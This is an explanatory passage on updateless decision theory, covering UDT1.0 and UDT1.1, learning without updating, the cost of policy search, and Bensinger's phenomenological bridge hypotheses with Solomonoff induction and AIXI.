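The bracket for *x* contains only one entry of the policy, π(*x*). Changing that entry has no effect on the other brackets, so the best policy maximises each bracket separately:

$$\pi^*(x)=\arg\max_y\sum_{w:\,o(w)=x}p(w)\,u(w,y)=\arg\max_y\sum_{w}P(w\mid x)\,u(w,y)$$

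The last step divides by P(*x*), the total weight of the worlds with input *x*, which doesn't change the ranking of outputs. The expression on the right is the rule a Bayesian follows after updating on *x*. UDT1.0 scores outputs for one input at a time instead of whole policies, but that makes no difference here because the other brackets are constants.

Philosophers know this calculation as an argument for updating. Peter M. Brown published it in 1976, and *Bayesian epistemology III* (Pettigrew 2012) gives a compact version. An agent knows that it will learn exactly one of several propositions and will then act on its revised beliefs. It must choose in advance how to revise them.

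One option is to conditionalize, that is, to adopt the old probabilities conditional on the proposition learned. Grouping the worlds by the proposition learned shows, as above, that no rule has a higher prior expected value than conditionalizing. *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) gives the same proof and notes that conditionalizing can do strictly better than other rules when it picks out a uniquely best act.

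Brown's proof therefore justifies updating by the same standard that UDT uses, the expected value of a plan according to the prior. Someone who updates only because of this proof has no reason to update in problems where it fails.

Accuracy is another reason to update. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes a version of the proof by Hilary Greaves and David Wallace that replaces the utility of acts with the accuracy of beliefs. With a suitable measure of accuracy, the plans with the highest expected accuracy are exactly the ones that conditionalize. The accuracy of someone's beliefs in one world doesn't depend on what they would have believed in another, so a predictor's rewards can't invalidate this version. An agent can therefore update its beliefs for the sake of accuracy and still choose its acts by policy. For example, a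 UDT agent that pays after heads can be certain that the coin landed heads.

The encyclopedia also describes two arguments that apply after the evidence has arrived. Hannes Leitgeb and Pettigrew calculate expected accuracy using only the worlds the evidence leaves open. Dmitri Gallow uses every world, but gives all possible beliefs the same neutral score in the worlds the evidence rules out. Both methods lead to conditionalization. Gallow's neutral scores have the same effect as the constant terms in Dai's sum, except that Gallow stipulates them.

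### When the proof fails

The regrouping is valid if the payoff in each world depends only on the agent's output for the input it receives in that world. Pettigrew defines the utility of an updating rule in a world as the utility of the act it leads to there, given the evidence available there, which builds in this condition. Arbital uses the same condition to distinguish the problems in which an updating theory can fairly be held responsible for its results from the wider class in which an updateless theory can. The payoff may depend only on behaviour given the inputs the agent actually gets if the theory updates, but on behaviour given any input if it is updateless.

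Counterfactual mugging violates the condition because the balance in the tails world depends on the output for "heads". The heads bracket, weighted by one half, contributes 0 if the agent pays and 50 if it refuses, so a Bayesian who considers only that bracket refuses. But the output for "heads" also affects the tails bracket, which contributes 5,050 if the agent would pay and 50 if it wouldn't, so we can no longer maximise the brackets separately.

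The proof fails for a different reason in XOR blackmail. The homeowner's policy affects whether the letter arrives, so the worlds can't be grouped by a fixed *o(w)*.

Newcomb's problem, by contrast, has a single relevant input, so it satisfies the condition and updating on that input changes nothing. The proof still doesn't settle whether to take one box or two, because it takes *u(w, y)* as given, and causal and evidential theorists disagree about what depends on *y*. *What is Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory?* points out that one must settle this disagreement before applying the ordinary Bayesian recipe.

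The proof also relies on a single prior. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, study agents that consider a set of probability distributions and choose the option with the best worst-case expected result. Such agents can disagree with their earlier plans even without a predictor. One of the paper's examples, from the statistician Peter Walley, involves two tosses of a fair coin in which the second toss may depend on the first in any way.

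Suppose such an agent can take a bet that wins $2 if the second toss is heads and loses $1 if it is tails. Before the first toss, the plan to take the bet whatever happens has an expected gain of 50 cents under every distribution in the set. After seeing the first toss, the agent knows only that the chance of heads on the second is somewhere between 0 and 1. The worst case is now a certain loss of $1, so the agent declines the bet. Grünwald and Halpern explain that the plan and the later choice can't conflict in this way if the agent uses a single distribution, and Dai's weights provide one.

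### Learning from an urn

Dai's example of learning is an urn with five red balls and five white ones. Balls don't go back into the urn after they are drawn. Before each draw, the agent states a probability *q* that the next ball will be red. It scores log₂ *q* if the ball is red and log₂(1 − *q*) if it is white. The agent's input is the list of colours drawn so far.

The ten balls can come out in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, and each order is a world with equal weight. The agent receives ten inputs in each world rather than one, but the proof still works, because the agent's predictions don't affect the draws and its total score is the sum of its scores on each draw. *What is Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory?* makes the general point that when utility is a sum of amounts earned at each move, an agent that forgets nothing can solve each information state as a separate problem.

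Half of the orders start with a red ball, so the best first prediction is 1/2. The policy also needs an entry for the input "red". That entry affects the score only in the 1,814,400 orders that start with red, of which 806,400 have a red ball second. If *r* is this proportion, 4/9, the average score from the entry is

$$r\log_2 q+(1-r)\log_2(1-q)$$

At the maximum, *r*/*q* = (1 − *r*)/(1 − *q*), so *q* = *r* = 4/9. A Bayesian who had seen one red ball would give the same answer, since four of the remaining nine balls are red. S never reduced the weight of the orders that start with white, but they don't affect the choice because the entry for "red" makes no difference in those orders.

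In general, the best prediction is the number of red balls left divided by the number of balls left. Dai printed a sample run of this policy:

| Draw | Red balls left, of total | Prediction | Ball drawn | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 10 | 0.50 | red | −1.00 |
| 2 | 4 of 9 | 0.44 | red | −2.17 |
| 3 | 3 of 8 | 0.38 | white | −2.85 |
| 4 | 3 of 7 | 0.43 | white | −3.66 |
| 5 | 3 of 6 | 0.50 | red | −4.66 |
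| 6 | 2 of 5 | 0.40 | red | −5.98 |
| 7 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | red | −7.98 |
| 8–10 | none | 0 | white | −7.98 |

The final score is −7.98 for every order. There are 252 possible sequences of colours, and the probabilities this policy assigns to the colours drawn always multiply to 1/252. An agent that ignored its input and predicted 1/2 every time would score −10.

The outputs match a Bayesian's beliefs because logarithmic scoring rewards honest probabilities. If the score were just the probability assigned to the colour drawn, the best output after one red ball would be a probability of 0 for red, since white is then slightly more likely. The outputs would no longer look like beliefs, even though the urn and the weights would be the same.

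Dai suggests that S could find the policy by deduction, or could approximate it by generating random functions from histories to predictions and keeping the one with the best average score. The random search would be far too slow. There are 671 possible histories before a draw, and even if predictions are limited to the 11 values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, the number of policies has 699 digits. If the agent handles each history separately, it has only 671 × 11 = 7,381 options to evaluate. Where the condition holds, an agent that accepts UDT therefore has a good practical reason to update anyway.

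### Learning when there is a predictor

A UDT agent can also learn in problems that don't meet the condition. Suppose the coin in counterfactual mugging is either fair or double-headed, each with prior probability one half. The agent has seen several earlier tosses all land heads, and its input contains this record and the result of the final toss. If the final toss had landed tails, a perfect predictor would have forecast the agent's output on the same record followed by heads.

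The payoff in one world now depends on the output in another, but only when the two worlds share a record. We can therefore still group the worlds by record and maximise each group separately. After *k* earlier heads, the probability of tails on the final toss, given only the record, is

$$P(\text{tails}\mid k\text{ heads})=\frac{1}{2(1+2^k)}$$

Paying is the better policy when this probability is above 1/101. The agent therefore pays if it has seen up to five earlier heads and refuses if it has seen six or more, whereas an updating agent refuses in every case. The updateless agent learns from the record exactly as a Bayesian would and disregards only the final toss.

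How much a UDT agent can learn therefore depends on how many of its possible inputs a predictor links together. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* considers the extreme case. It describes a view that it says may be the original one: an agent should honour the commitments it would have made as early as possible, even before it existed, in case others reasoned about its code when deciding whether to create it. If they considered its whole policy, every input is linked to every other, and the agent can't divide the worlds into groups. An agent whose prior gives far too much weight to some imaginary rewarder could then keep making sacrifices to it, whatever it observed.

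The post extends the objection to mathematics. An agent that commits itself using its early beliefs about logic may follow a bad strategy forever because it was once wrong about a calculation. Ordinary Bayesians can also get stuck with a bad prior, but the post's author expects those with reasonable priors to come to agree in practice, and thinks updatelessness removes this reassurance. A carefully built prior might help by making nearly all commitments look bad until the agent is well informed, but the post doesn't offer one. The objection is serious for agents that commit while knowing almost nothing, but much weaker in the urn example, where a UDT agent and a Bayesian with the same prior make the same predictions and correct the same mistakes.

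### The input in each world

All of these calculations, and so the argument that a UDT agent can learn without updating, have assumed *o(w)*, the function that gives the input the agent receives in each world, without explaining where it comes from. In the urn program, *o(w)* is easy to find because a line of code passes the list of past draws to S. For a physical universe, Dai says to look into the program and find every place where it calls S with input X. But such a program doesn't label the agent, so it has no line that calls S, and nothing in it marks some of the particles as the agent's data. If the universe contains two copies of the agent with different memories, there is no single input for *o(w)* to give. The philosophers' proofs similarly assume that the possible pieces of evidence form a partition, so that exactly one of them is true in each world.

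## Why must the whole policy be chosen at once, and what does that cost?

UDT1.0 looks for the best output for the input it has received. In the problems so far, this has led to the best policy because either only one input called for a decision or the score split into a separate sum for each input. Dai had assumed that it always would, but in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)* (2010) gave a counterexample and a correction, now known as UDT1.1.

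### Two copies that must differ

Two copies of an agent run the same algorithm S and have the same preferences. One receives the input 1 and the other receives the input 2. Each outputs A or B. If their outputs differ, each copy gets $10, and if they match, neither gets anything. The world program, returning the total, is:

```
def world():
    first = S(1)
    second = S(2)
    return 20 if first != second else 0
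```

The copy with input 1 has to score A and B. Let *q* be the probability that the other copy outputs A. If *q* doesn't depend on this copy's own output, A is worth 20(1 − *q*) and B is worth 20*q*. Nothing in the problem favours either letter, so *q* should be 1/2, and the outputs tie. If S breaks ties alphabetically, both copies output A and get nothing. If both copies think *q* is 0.6, both output B and get nothing. If each copy reasons that the other runs the same code and will probably agree with it, the value of both outputs falls equally. If each copy tossed its own coin, they would differ half the time, for an expected total of $10.

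There are only four maps from inputs to outputs:

| Output on 1 | Output on 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $20 |
| B | A | $20 |
| B | B | $0 |

Two maps tie for first place, but an alphabetical tie-break now works because both copies rank the same list. Both choose "A on 1, B on 2", and each looks up the entry for its own input. In general, UDT1.1 finds the best map without using its input, then applies the map to that input.

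The earlier method of maximising one sum per input fails here because the total can't be split into one number for the output on 1 plus another for the output on 2. If it could, the values of the two matching maps would add up to the same amount as those of the two mismatched maps, but the matching maps add up to $0 and the mismatched maps to $40.

The same fault can occur without a tie. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an agent presses a red or a green button. The experimenter then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round, and asks it to choose again. The agent earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. Suppose that in each round the agent thinks its other self will press green with probability *g*. Pressing green is then worth 10*g* and pressing red is worth 5(1 − *g*), so UDT1.0 presses red whenever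 *g* is below 1/3. It ends up with $5, and its prediction that its other self would probably press red turns out to be correct. If the two rounds had looked identical, the agent would have had only one input, so a single output would have determined both presses and UDT1.0 would have chosen green.

LessWrong's wiki entry, *Updateless Decision Theory*, describes a similar case in which the other self is only simulated. The agent sees how a coin landed and chooses between $10 and $20, but it gets nothing unless it would have made the same choice had the coin landed the other way. UDT1.0 may take the $10, depending on its prior, while UDT1.1 always takes the $20.

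In versions of UDT that use proofs instead of probabilities, the fault can appear even when the right choice is obvious. Suppose an experimenter tells each of two copies which of two buttons to press, and pays $500 if both obey, $100 if only one does, and nothing if neither does. Obeying is better whatever the other copy does. But a proof-based UDT1.0 searches for a theorem of the form "if I give this output on this input, I get this much", and it may find none, because the amount also depends on what S outputs on the other input. UDT1.1 can prove that the map "obey on every input" earns $500.

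### Could a better module have solved it?

One reply to Dai was that UDT1.0 needed no correction. The theory leaves its mathematical intuition module unspecified, so a builder could install one that makes these predictions with certainty:

| Input received | Output considered | Predicted output of the other copy | Predicted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | $20 |
| 1 | B | B | $0 |
| 2 | A | A | $0 |
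| 2 | B | A | $20 |

The copy with input 1 then outputs A, the copy with input 2 outputs B, and they collect the $20. The module's counterfactual is also correct. If someone had forced the first copy to output B, the second would still have output B, and they would have got nothing.

A critic answered that the builder had cheated by picking predictions that produce the right answer. A builder who can do that could make UDT1.0 do anything in any problem, including the worst thing available. The module is supposed to be a general algorithm that examines a world program and estimates what follows from an output, and it cannot infer from this program that the second copy will output B.

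The defender then tried to derive the module from general conditions. The module should be certain, and it should be right about both the utility the agent will get and what would happen if someone forced a single output to change. Only the module above and its mirror image meet these conditions, and the copies win with either. But the builder still has to pick one of the two, which amounts to choosing a policy in advance and installing it as a set of beliefs.

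A module can also meet all of the defender's conditions and still leave UDT1.0 with half of what it could have had in the game with red and green buttons. This module predicts in each round that the agent's other press is red. The agent presses red twice and gets $5, as predicted. The module also correctly predicts that switching a single press to green would have earned nothing.

### A game among possible selves

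Pressing red twice is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of moves in which no player would do better by changing only its own move. The players are the agent's possible selves, one for each input it might receive. They all have the same utility function, because a UDT agent weights every possible world by its prior probability, whatever the agent has observed. If the agent updated, the players would have different aims, since each would care only about the worlds consistent with its observation.

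Under UDT1.0, each player chooses its own best move given what it expects from the others, while under UDT1.1 the players act as a team with a single plan. The best joint plan is always an equilibrium, because a player who could improve on it alone would raise the shared score above its maximum. But an equilibrium can still be worse than the best joint plan, as pressing red twice shows. In the game with two copies, both equilibria are optimal, but players who choose separately may not reach either of them.

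Causal reasoners can get stuck in a bad equilibrium even when there is only one input. In the absent-minded driver problem, a driver passes two exits that look the same and can't remember whether one has already gone by. In a variant from *CDT EDT UDT*, leaving at the first exit is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2, so the driver should keep going. But a driver whose policy is always to leave can be sure of being at the first exit. Driving on this once would lead to the second exit, where the driver would follow the policy and leave, getting 0. The driver therefore leaves at the first exit and gets 1. UDT1.0 avoids this problem because both exits give the same input, so it evaluates one output for both. It can still get stuck this way when the inputs differ.

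The team approach also needs a shared utility function. Dai later asked about two agents that are identical except for their preferences. They again get nothing if their outputs match, but one mismatched pair gives them 4 and 5, and the other gives them 5 and 4. Each agent prefers a different pair, so UDT1.1 has no shared utility function to maximise. Choosing a whole policy therefore lets an agent coordinate with itself, but doesn't settle bargaining between agents with different preferences.

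### UDT1.1 stated exactly

In McAllister's notation, the correction replaces the module's M(X, Y, E) with M(*f*, E), the probability that the world programs have the histories in E if the algorithm implements the whole map *f*. The agent chooses the map with the highest value of

$$EU(f)=\sum_E M(f,E)\,U(E)$$

The input doesn't appear in this formula, so the agent can calculate the best map once, store it, and look up every answer from then on.

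To find out how long the calculation takes, we need a more detailed model. Diffractor (2024), in *UDT1.01*, a series of posts about turning UDT into something a computer could run, provides one. There is a finite set *O* of observations, a finite set *A* of actions, and a fixed number *n* of steps. The agent's input at each step is its history, the string of observations so far. A policy π assigns an action to every history shorter than *n*. An environment is a function

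$$e:\Pi\times O^{<n}\to\Delta O$$

where Π is the set of policies, *O*^{<n} is the set of histories shorter than *n*, and Δ*O* is the set of probability distributions over the next observation. A policy and an environment together give a probability distribution over complete histories, written π ⋈ *e*. A utility function *U* gives each complete history a score between 0 and 1. UDT1.1 then follows the policy

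$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi\bowtie e}[U]$$

In most models of this kind, the next observation depends only on earlier observations and the actions the agent has actually taken. Here it can depend on the whole policy, including what the agent would do after histories that never occur. In counterfactual mugging, the agent observes a reward after "tails" if π(heads) is "pay". In XOR blackmail, the agent's first observation is the letter with 99% probability if π(letter) is "pay", and with 1% probability if π(letter) is "refuse". Like the earlier calculations, the model takes the agent's observations as given.

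### The size of the search

Suppose there are two possible observations, two actions and five steps. The agent has to act after one history of length zero, two of length one, four of length two, eight of length three and sixteen of length four. That makes

$$1+2+4+8+16=31$$

decision points, and 2³¹ = 2,147,483,648 policies. With ten steps, there are 1,023 decision points, and the number of policies has 308 digits. In general, when there are at least two observations, the number of policies is

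$$|A|^{\,(|O|^n-1)/(|O|-1)}$$

This is doubly exponential because the exponent grows exponentially with the number of steps. In an ordinary problem without predictors, the agent could work backwards from the last step, comparing two actions at each of the 31 points, for a total of only 62 evaluations.

No method avoids the search in every environment. For any policy, there is an environment that gives a good outcome if the agent follows exactly that policy and a terrible one otherwise. The policy works like a password with 31 binary digits, where a near miss is no better than any other wrong guess. An agent that knows only that it is in some environment of this type can do no better than test the policies one by one.

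Demski and colleagues conclude that nobody can build a powerful agent by fixing its response to every observation in one large computation. Such an agent has to do some new thinking in new situations. Their theorems about UDT show the same trade-off. The proof that a UDT1.1 agent has no reason to rewrite itself takes only a few lines. If utility depends only on outward behaviour, a policy that includes rewriting can't beat one of behaving as the rewritten agent would. But this agent makes a single decision, so it never has to trust a later self whose choices it can't foresee.

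### What the prior has to contain

The agent must already know *e* to do the search. In the five-step example, *e* must include a probability for each of the 31 histories under each of the two billion policies, about 67 billion numbers. Other agents can learn from experience who can predict them, how accurately, and which commitments benefit them, but a UDT1.1 agent has to start with a prior that covers all of this. Diffractor thinks this explains why work on UDT had made so little progress in a decade.

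The diagnosis comes from learning theory, which asks whether an algorithm would learn to behave well in every environment in some set. If the set is too varied, no algorithm can do this. Suppose each string of 20 binary digits either has some property or lacks it, and any pattern is possible. There are 1,048,576 strings, and checking half of them reveals nothing about the rest. A learner can succeed only if the possible patterns are limited in some way.

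The set of all environments that depend on the agent's policy is richer still. Whatever algorithm an agent uses, it follows some policy, and some environment rewards only a different policy. Diffractor therefore predicts that any prior with which UDT provably does well will favour a much smaller set of environments that an agent could have learned about.

The criticism applies to UDT most strongly in the problems that set it apart from other theories. Every Bayesian needs a prior, and the UDT agent learned well enough from Dai's urn. But in counterfactual mugging, an agent that has seen heads never observes what the predictor would have done after tails. If its prior is wrong about that, later observations in the same game may not correct it.

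### How far UDT1.01 got

Diffractor's remedy is to assume less variety. In the main model, the probability of the next observation is an affine function of the agent's action probabilities, meaning a constant plus a weighted sum. With two actions and two observations, labelled 0 and 1, we can write this as

$$P(1\mid h)=c_h+\sum_{h'}m_h(h')\,a(h')$$

where *a(h′)* is the probability that the agent takes action 1 after history *h′*, and *m_h(h′)* is the influence of that choice on what follows *h*. If the influence is 0.03, switching from action 0 to action 1 raises the probability by three percentage points, whatever the agent does elsewhere. Each of the 31 histories now needs 31 influences and a constant, so 992 numbers describe the environment instead of 67 billion.

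This assumption also limits how much a policy can affect any one event. The policy that always takes the action that raises *P*(1 | *h*) and the policy that always takes the opposite action give probabilities that differ by the sum of the sizes of the influences. Since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, that sum can't exceed 1. An environment that requires one exact policy doesn't fit the model, because the effect of each action depends on all the others.

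Influences also help make precise the worry that UDT will keep honouring foolish early commitments. Diffractor compares the probability of reaching a history with the influence the agent's choice there has on the first observation. If the probability is much larger, the agent will mostly do what works well from that point on, and if the influence is much larger, it will mostly serve its earliest self. It is reasonable to require that the fraction of steps on which the agent defers to any given early self falls to zero over a long run.

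But the assumption excludes Dai's problem. If the two copies output A with probabilities *a*₁ and *a*₂, their outputs differ with probability *a*₁(1 − *a*₂) + *a*₂(1 − *a*₁). This contains the product *a*₁*a*₂, so it isn't a weighted sum. Diffractor accepts this and aims for an algorithm closer to UDT1.0 that doesn't attempt such coordination.

Expected utility can fail to be affine even when the probabilities are. Suppose an agent can take a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster. It gets 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared, and the monster is prepared with the same probability *p* that the agent fights. The expected utility is

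$$p(1-p)+0.5(1-p)=0.5+0.5p-p^2$$

which is highest at *p* = 1/4, where it equals 9/16. Whether to fight a little more often depends on how often the agent already fights, so it needs an estimate of its own policy.

Diffractor suggests that the agent should estimate its own policy, then take whichever action it would do better to take slightly more often. The agent fights if it expects to fight less than a quarter of the time, and plays safe if it expects to fight more often than that. If its beliefs about itself are accurate, they should settle around 1/4. This is a form of gradient ascent, which improves a policy in small steps and may stop at one that is better than similar policies but not the best overall. In the game with red and green buttons, the agent ends up pressing green if it starts with more than a one-third chance of pressing green in each round, and red if it starts with less.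 Diffractor hopes that such traps are rare when there are many decision points, by analogy with neural networks, which gradient methods train well despite a similar lack of guarantees.

An agent also learns things while computing its policy. It may work out that a certain commitment is advantageous, and react to that result without having planned how. It could add such results to its table of inputs, but filling in the larger table would produce still more results that it hadn't planned for. Diffractor concludes that no agent can be completely updateless, and that a practical one must first learn which world it is in and then make plans that take every branch into account.

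This work led to the algorithm UDT1.01. According to a result Diffractor describes, mixing a little UDT1.01 into what an agent already does after a given history helps at least as much as mixing in a little of any other algorithm. The result relies on assumptions that Diffractor considers worryingly strong.

The algorithm also needs a source of beliefs about mathematics. The natural candidate was a logical inductor, which sets the probabilities of mathematical statements as prices in a market of simulated traders. According to the fifth part of *UDT1.01*, the traders can look at the price of any statement before they bet, so an agent can't get one probability without computing the whole market. The market also covers too few statements, because their number grows polynomially with running time while the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. Diffractor planned ten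 posts, with the algorithm in the eighth, but only five had appeared by December 2025.

### Later progress

Demski and colleagues also returned to UDT1.0 in 2025, because it doesn't require the agent to foresee all its later choices. Their best theorem is that a UDT1.0 agent has no reason to rewrite itself to change a later choice if two conditions hold. The agent must expect no coordination problems of the kind Dai found, and it must be able to tell how good the best joint choice is before it knows what that choice is. They compare the second condition to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move.

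The agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) still chooses a whole policy, but only from a limited set of candidates. It calculates each candidate's worst-case expected reward over a set of environments, picks the policy with the highest, and draws an action from it. The environment receives the policy as well as the action, so it can contain a predictor. If there is only one environment, the worst case is the ordinary expected value, and the agent ranks its candidates as UDT1.1 would.

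Agents that plan for the worst case can reject their own plans after updating, as in Walley's example with two coin tosses. Infra-Bayesian theory prevents this by having the agent retain, for each environment, the probability that it would have reached its present situation and the utility it expected from the branches it didn't reach. This lets the agent learn while getting some of the benefits of updatelessness.

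The number of candidates remains a problem. Even if the agent considered only three probabilities for an action (0, 1/2 and 1) at each of the 31 decision points in the earlier example, it would have to compare 3³¹ policies, or about 618 trillion.

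## What is a phenomenological bridge, and why might an agent need one?

A program that describes a physical universe doesn't label the agent's data, so an agent that wants to test a theory of physics seems to need a bridging rule that matches physical states to its data. If the agent assigns the rule a probability and revises that probability on evidence, the rule is a bridge hypothesis.

Rob Bensinger examined these rules in a series of LessWrong posts between December 2013 and March 2014. The first, *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, grew out of notes by Yudkowsky. It introduces the problem of naturalized induction, which is how a reasoner that is a physical process should form beliefs about a world that contains it.

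### Cai's two hypotheses

Bensinger's toy agent, Cai, receives four colours at a time, each cyan, yellow or magenta. So far it has received CYYM, CYYY, CYCM and CYYY, and it has to predict the next four colours.

Cai assumes that its world is a three-by-three grid of white, black and grey tiles, and that fixed laws determine how each tile changes, given the tiles above, below and beside it. It also assumes that it is the black tile in the centre, so it can sense only the four tiles it touches. It reads each group of colours as the colours of its southern, western, northern and eastern neighbours, in that order.

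Hypothesis A has a simple bridge. Black tiles look cyan, white ones yellow and grey ones magenta. Its physics is more complicated:

- Adjacent grey and white tiles exchange shades, except that a white tile with a white tile on one side and a grey one on the other turns black.
- A black tile between two white ones turns white, unless it also touches a third white tile.

Hypothesis B keeps only the exchange of grey and white, with no exceptions. To make up for this, its bridge makes an exception for a grey tile to the north, which looks cyan, as if it were black.

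We can check both hypotheses by running their laws. In this table, W, B and G stand for white, black and grey, and each grid lists the top, middle and bottom rows.

| Moment | Grid under A | Grid under B | Colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WWW / WBG / BBB | WWW / WBG / BBB | CYYM |
| 2 | WWG / WBW / BBB | WWG / WBW / BBB | CYYY |
| 3 | WBW / WBG / BBB | WGW / WBG / BBB | CYCM |
| 4 | WWG / WBW / BBB | GWG / WBW / BBB | CYYY |
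| 5 | WBW / WBG / BBB | WGW / GBG / BBB | A: CYCM; B: CMCM |

The two worlds are identical for the first two moments. At the third, the northern tile is black under A and grey under B, but Cai sees cyan either way. At the fourth, they differ only in the top left corner, which Cai can't see. Under B, the grey in that corner then spreads to the western tile, so B predicts magenta in the second position, while A predicts yellow.

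One more reading would therefore decide between A and B, unless Cai is willing to adjust the bridge. Suppose the fifth reading is CYCM, as A predicts. Cai could keep B by adding a rule that grey tiles to the west look yellow. This rule fits all the earlier data, because under B the western tile had never been grey before. From then on B's grid alternates between its last two patterns, and the patched hypothesis makes the same predictions as A forever. But the two hypotheses still describe different worlds. At the fifth moment there is one grey tile under A and three under B, which would matter a great deal to an agent built to make grey tiles.

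### Bridges that are too free or too simple

In Bayesian terms, Cai has to give probabilities to pairs, each consisting of a world *W* and a bridge β. Given data *D*,

$$P(W,\beta\mid D)\propto P(D\mid W,\beta)\,P(W,\beta)$$

The first factor on the right depends on the bridge, because *W* describes tiles and *D* lists colours. The second factor is the prior. When two pairs fit the data equally well, as A and the patched B do, only the prior can separate them. The prior has to penalise complexity in the bridge as well as in the physics.

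If complicated bridges are penalized too lightly, an agent can make any world fit its experience. Bensinger's example is a universe consisting of a single apricot, with a separate link from each of its atoms to some complex experience. A commenter discussed a similar case from Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real*, in which an elaborate code reads the states of a rock's atoms as an agent's thoughts. The commenter argued that the agent couldn't go on believing it was the rock, because a code fitted to past data would fail on the next few observations and ordinary induction would discard it. This is a good reply if the agent fixes its bridge in advance, but an agent that can add a new exception after every failure never has to give up the belief, so it needs the complexity penalty to guard against such bridges.

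An agent that favors simple bridges too strongly makes the opposite error. Under the simplest possible bridge, whatever the agent experiences exists exactly as experienced. With that rule, Cai would conclude that the world consists of cyan, yellow and magenta patches. Bensinger gives no formula for the right balance, and finding one is part of the open problem.

### What "phenomenological" means here

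Bensinger uses "phenomenology" to mean an agent's models of its own introspected data, though the word usually suggests conscious experience. Data are any internal facts that the agent compares with its hypotheses and uses to revise them. A machine's data could include how much memory it is using, since that is evidence that the universe contains a copy of the machine with at least that much memory.

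None of this requires Cai to be conscious. Bensinger says Cai "believes" something when Cai weighs predictions and selects actions as if it were true. One commenter was puzzled to find no subjective experience on introspection, only a chain of causes from retina to action. Bensinger answered that representations can be unconscious and that an agent needn't be able to introspect on its own bridge hypotheses. Bensinger thinks the "hard problem" of consciousness concerns bridges of this kind, but the argument about Cai doesn't depend on how that problem is solved.

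Besides connecting sensations to their outside causes, a bridge might link a decision to the movement that follows it, or identify an experience with a state of the agent's own hardware. Bensinger imagines an AI that can decode its visual field into binary digits and then examines its own transistors under a microscope, finding that each has either a positive or a negative voltage. Even in this very favourable case, the AI has to work out whether positive voltage corresponds to 1 or to 0.

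### A mismatch of types

Bensinger compares the difficulty to a type error, like the one a programmer gets when comparing a number with a piece of text. A physical theory describes atoms or quantum fields, while visual data arrive in the agent's own format, such as "red" or "green". Even if Cai called its tiles cyan, yellow and magenta, it would still have to connect the cyan it perceives with the cyan it supposes is in the world.

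Ignoring the difference leads to other mistakes. In *Bridge Collapse*, Bensinger (2014) describes TALE-SPIN, a story-writing program from 1976. In one of its stories, Henry Ant falls into a river near his friend Bill Bird, and the story ends with "Gravity drowned." The program represented falling as gravity moving a character, so it placed gravity in the river too. It had Bill rescue Henry, but it treated gravity as a character that had no friends and couldn't swim.

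A designer could avoid uncertain bridges by giving the AI bridge axioms, rules that it can never revise. Bensinger rejects this because the designers don't know for certain how the machine's data arise from physics. They may be wrong about the physics itself, and preventing the AI from revising the rules wouldn't make up for what they don't know. A rule that was correct at first may also fail later, when someone replaces a camera or moves the program to new hardware.

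Another commenter objected that bridging rules are useful for efficiency but not logically necessary. Cai could write each hypothesis as a single program that outputs colours, and its predictions would be the same whether or not the program used tiles internally.

This is right about prediction, but A and the patched B output the same colours forever, so an agent that judged programs only by their output would treat them as the same hypothesis. It could not ask how many grey tiles there are, or what it would see if someone rewired its sensors. Those questions require a world and a bridge that can be varied independently.

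### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

The best-known formal theory of induction takes the commenter's approach. Ray Solomonoff's method considers every program that a universal computer *U* can run. A program *p* that is ℓ(*p*) bits long gets the weight 2^(−ℓ(*p*)), so each additional bit halves it. The weight of a string of data *x* is the total for all the programs whose output begins with *x*:

$$\xi(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

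As data arrive, the method discards programs whose predictions don't match them and uses the rest to predict what comes next. No real computer can calculate the sum exactly, so the method is an ideal to measure other methods against.

Marcus Hutter's AIXI extends this ideal to an agent that acts. At each step AIXI outputs an action *a* and receives a percept *e*, consisting of an observation and a numerical reward. It chooses the action that begins the plan with the highest expected total reward. Its hypotheses are programs that read the actions and output the percepts:

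$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p,\,a_{1:t})=e_{1:t}}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The subscript 1:*t* means everything from the first step to step *t*. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still treats AIXI as the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence, so a flaw in AIXI's design would matter even though nobody can build it.

In the second formula the actions are given to *p* from outside. A program can describe a universe down to the chips inside a robot, but it doesn't produce the actions it reads. This separation is a Cartesian boundary, a fixed line assumed in advance between an agent and its environment, which only specified inputs and outputs can cross. Bensinger took the name from Descartes, who held that mind and body affect each other but can exist apart. Hutter accepts the description. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025)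 call the original AIXI a Cartesian dualist and compare it to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons without supposing that the game is simulating the player.

*Bridge Collapse* reduces the arrangement to two simple computers, Alice and Everett. Each bit one outputs becomes the other's next input. Alice assigns a 25% probability to each of four hypotheses: Everett always outputs 0, always outputs 1, copies Alice's last bit, or reverses it. If Alice outputs 1 and gets back 1, "always 1" and "copies" rise to 50% each and the other two fall to zero.

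Alice could consider billions more hypotheses of this kind and learn to deal with almost any Everett, but they would all be about which bits Everett sends. None would describe Everett editing Alice's memory or switching Alice off, though people can easily imagine something similar, such as a pill that erases memories. Alice does have a bridging rule, which is that every bit is received as it was sent. But this rule is an axiom of the sort that Bensinger rejects, and it is false of any machine that its surroundings can damage.

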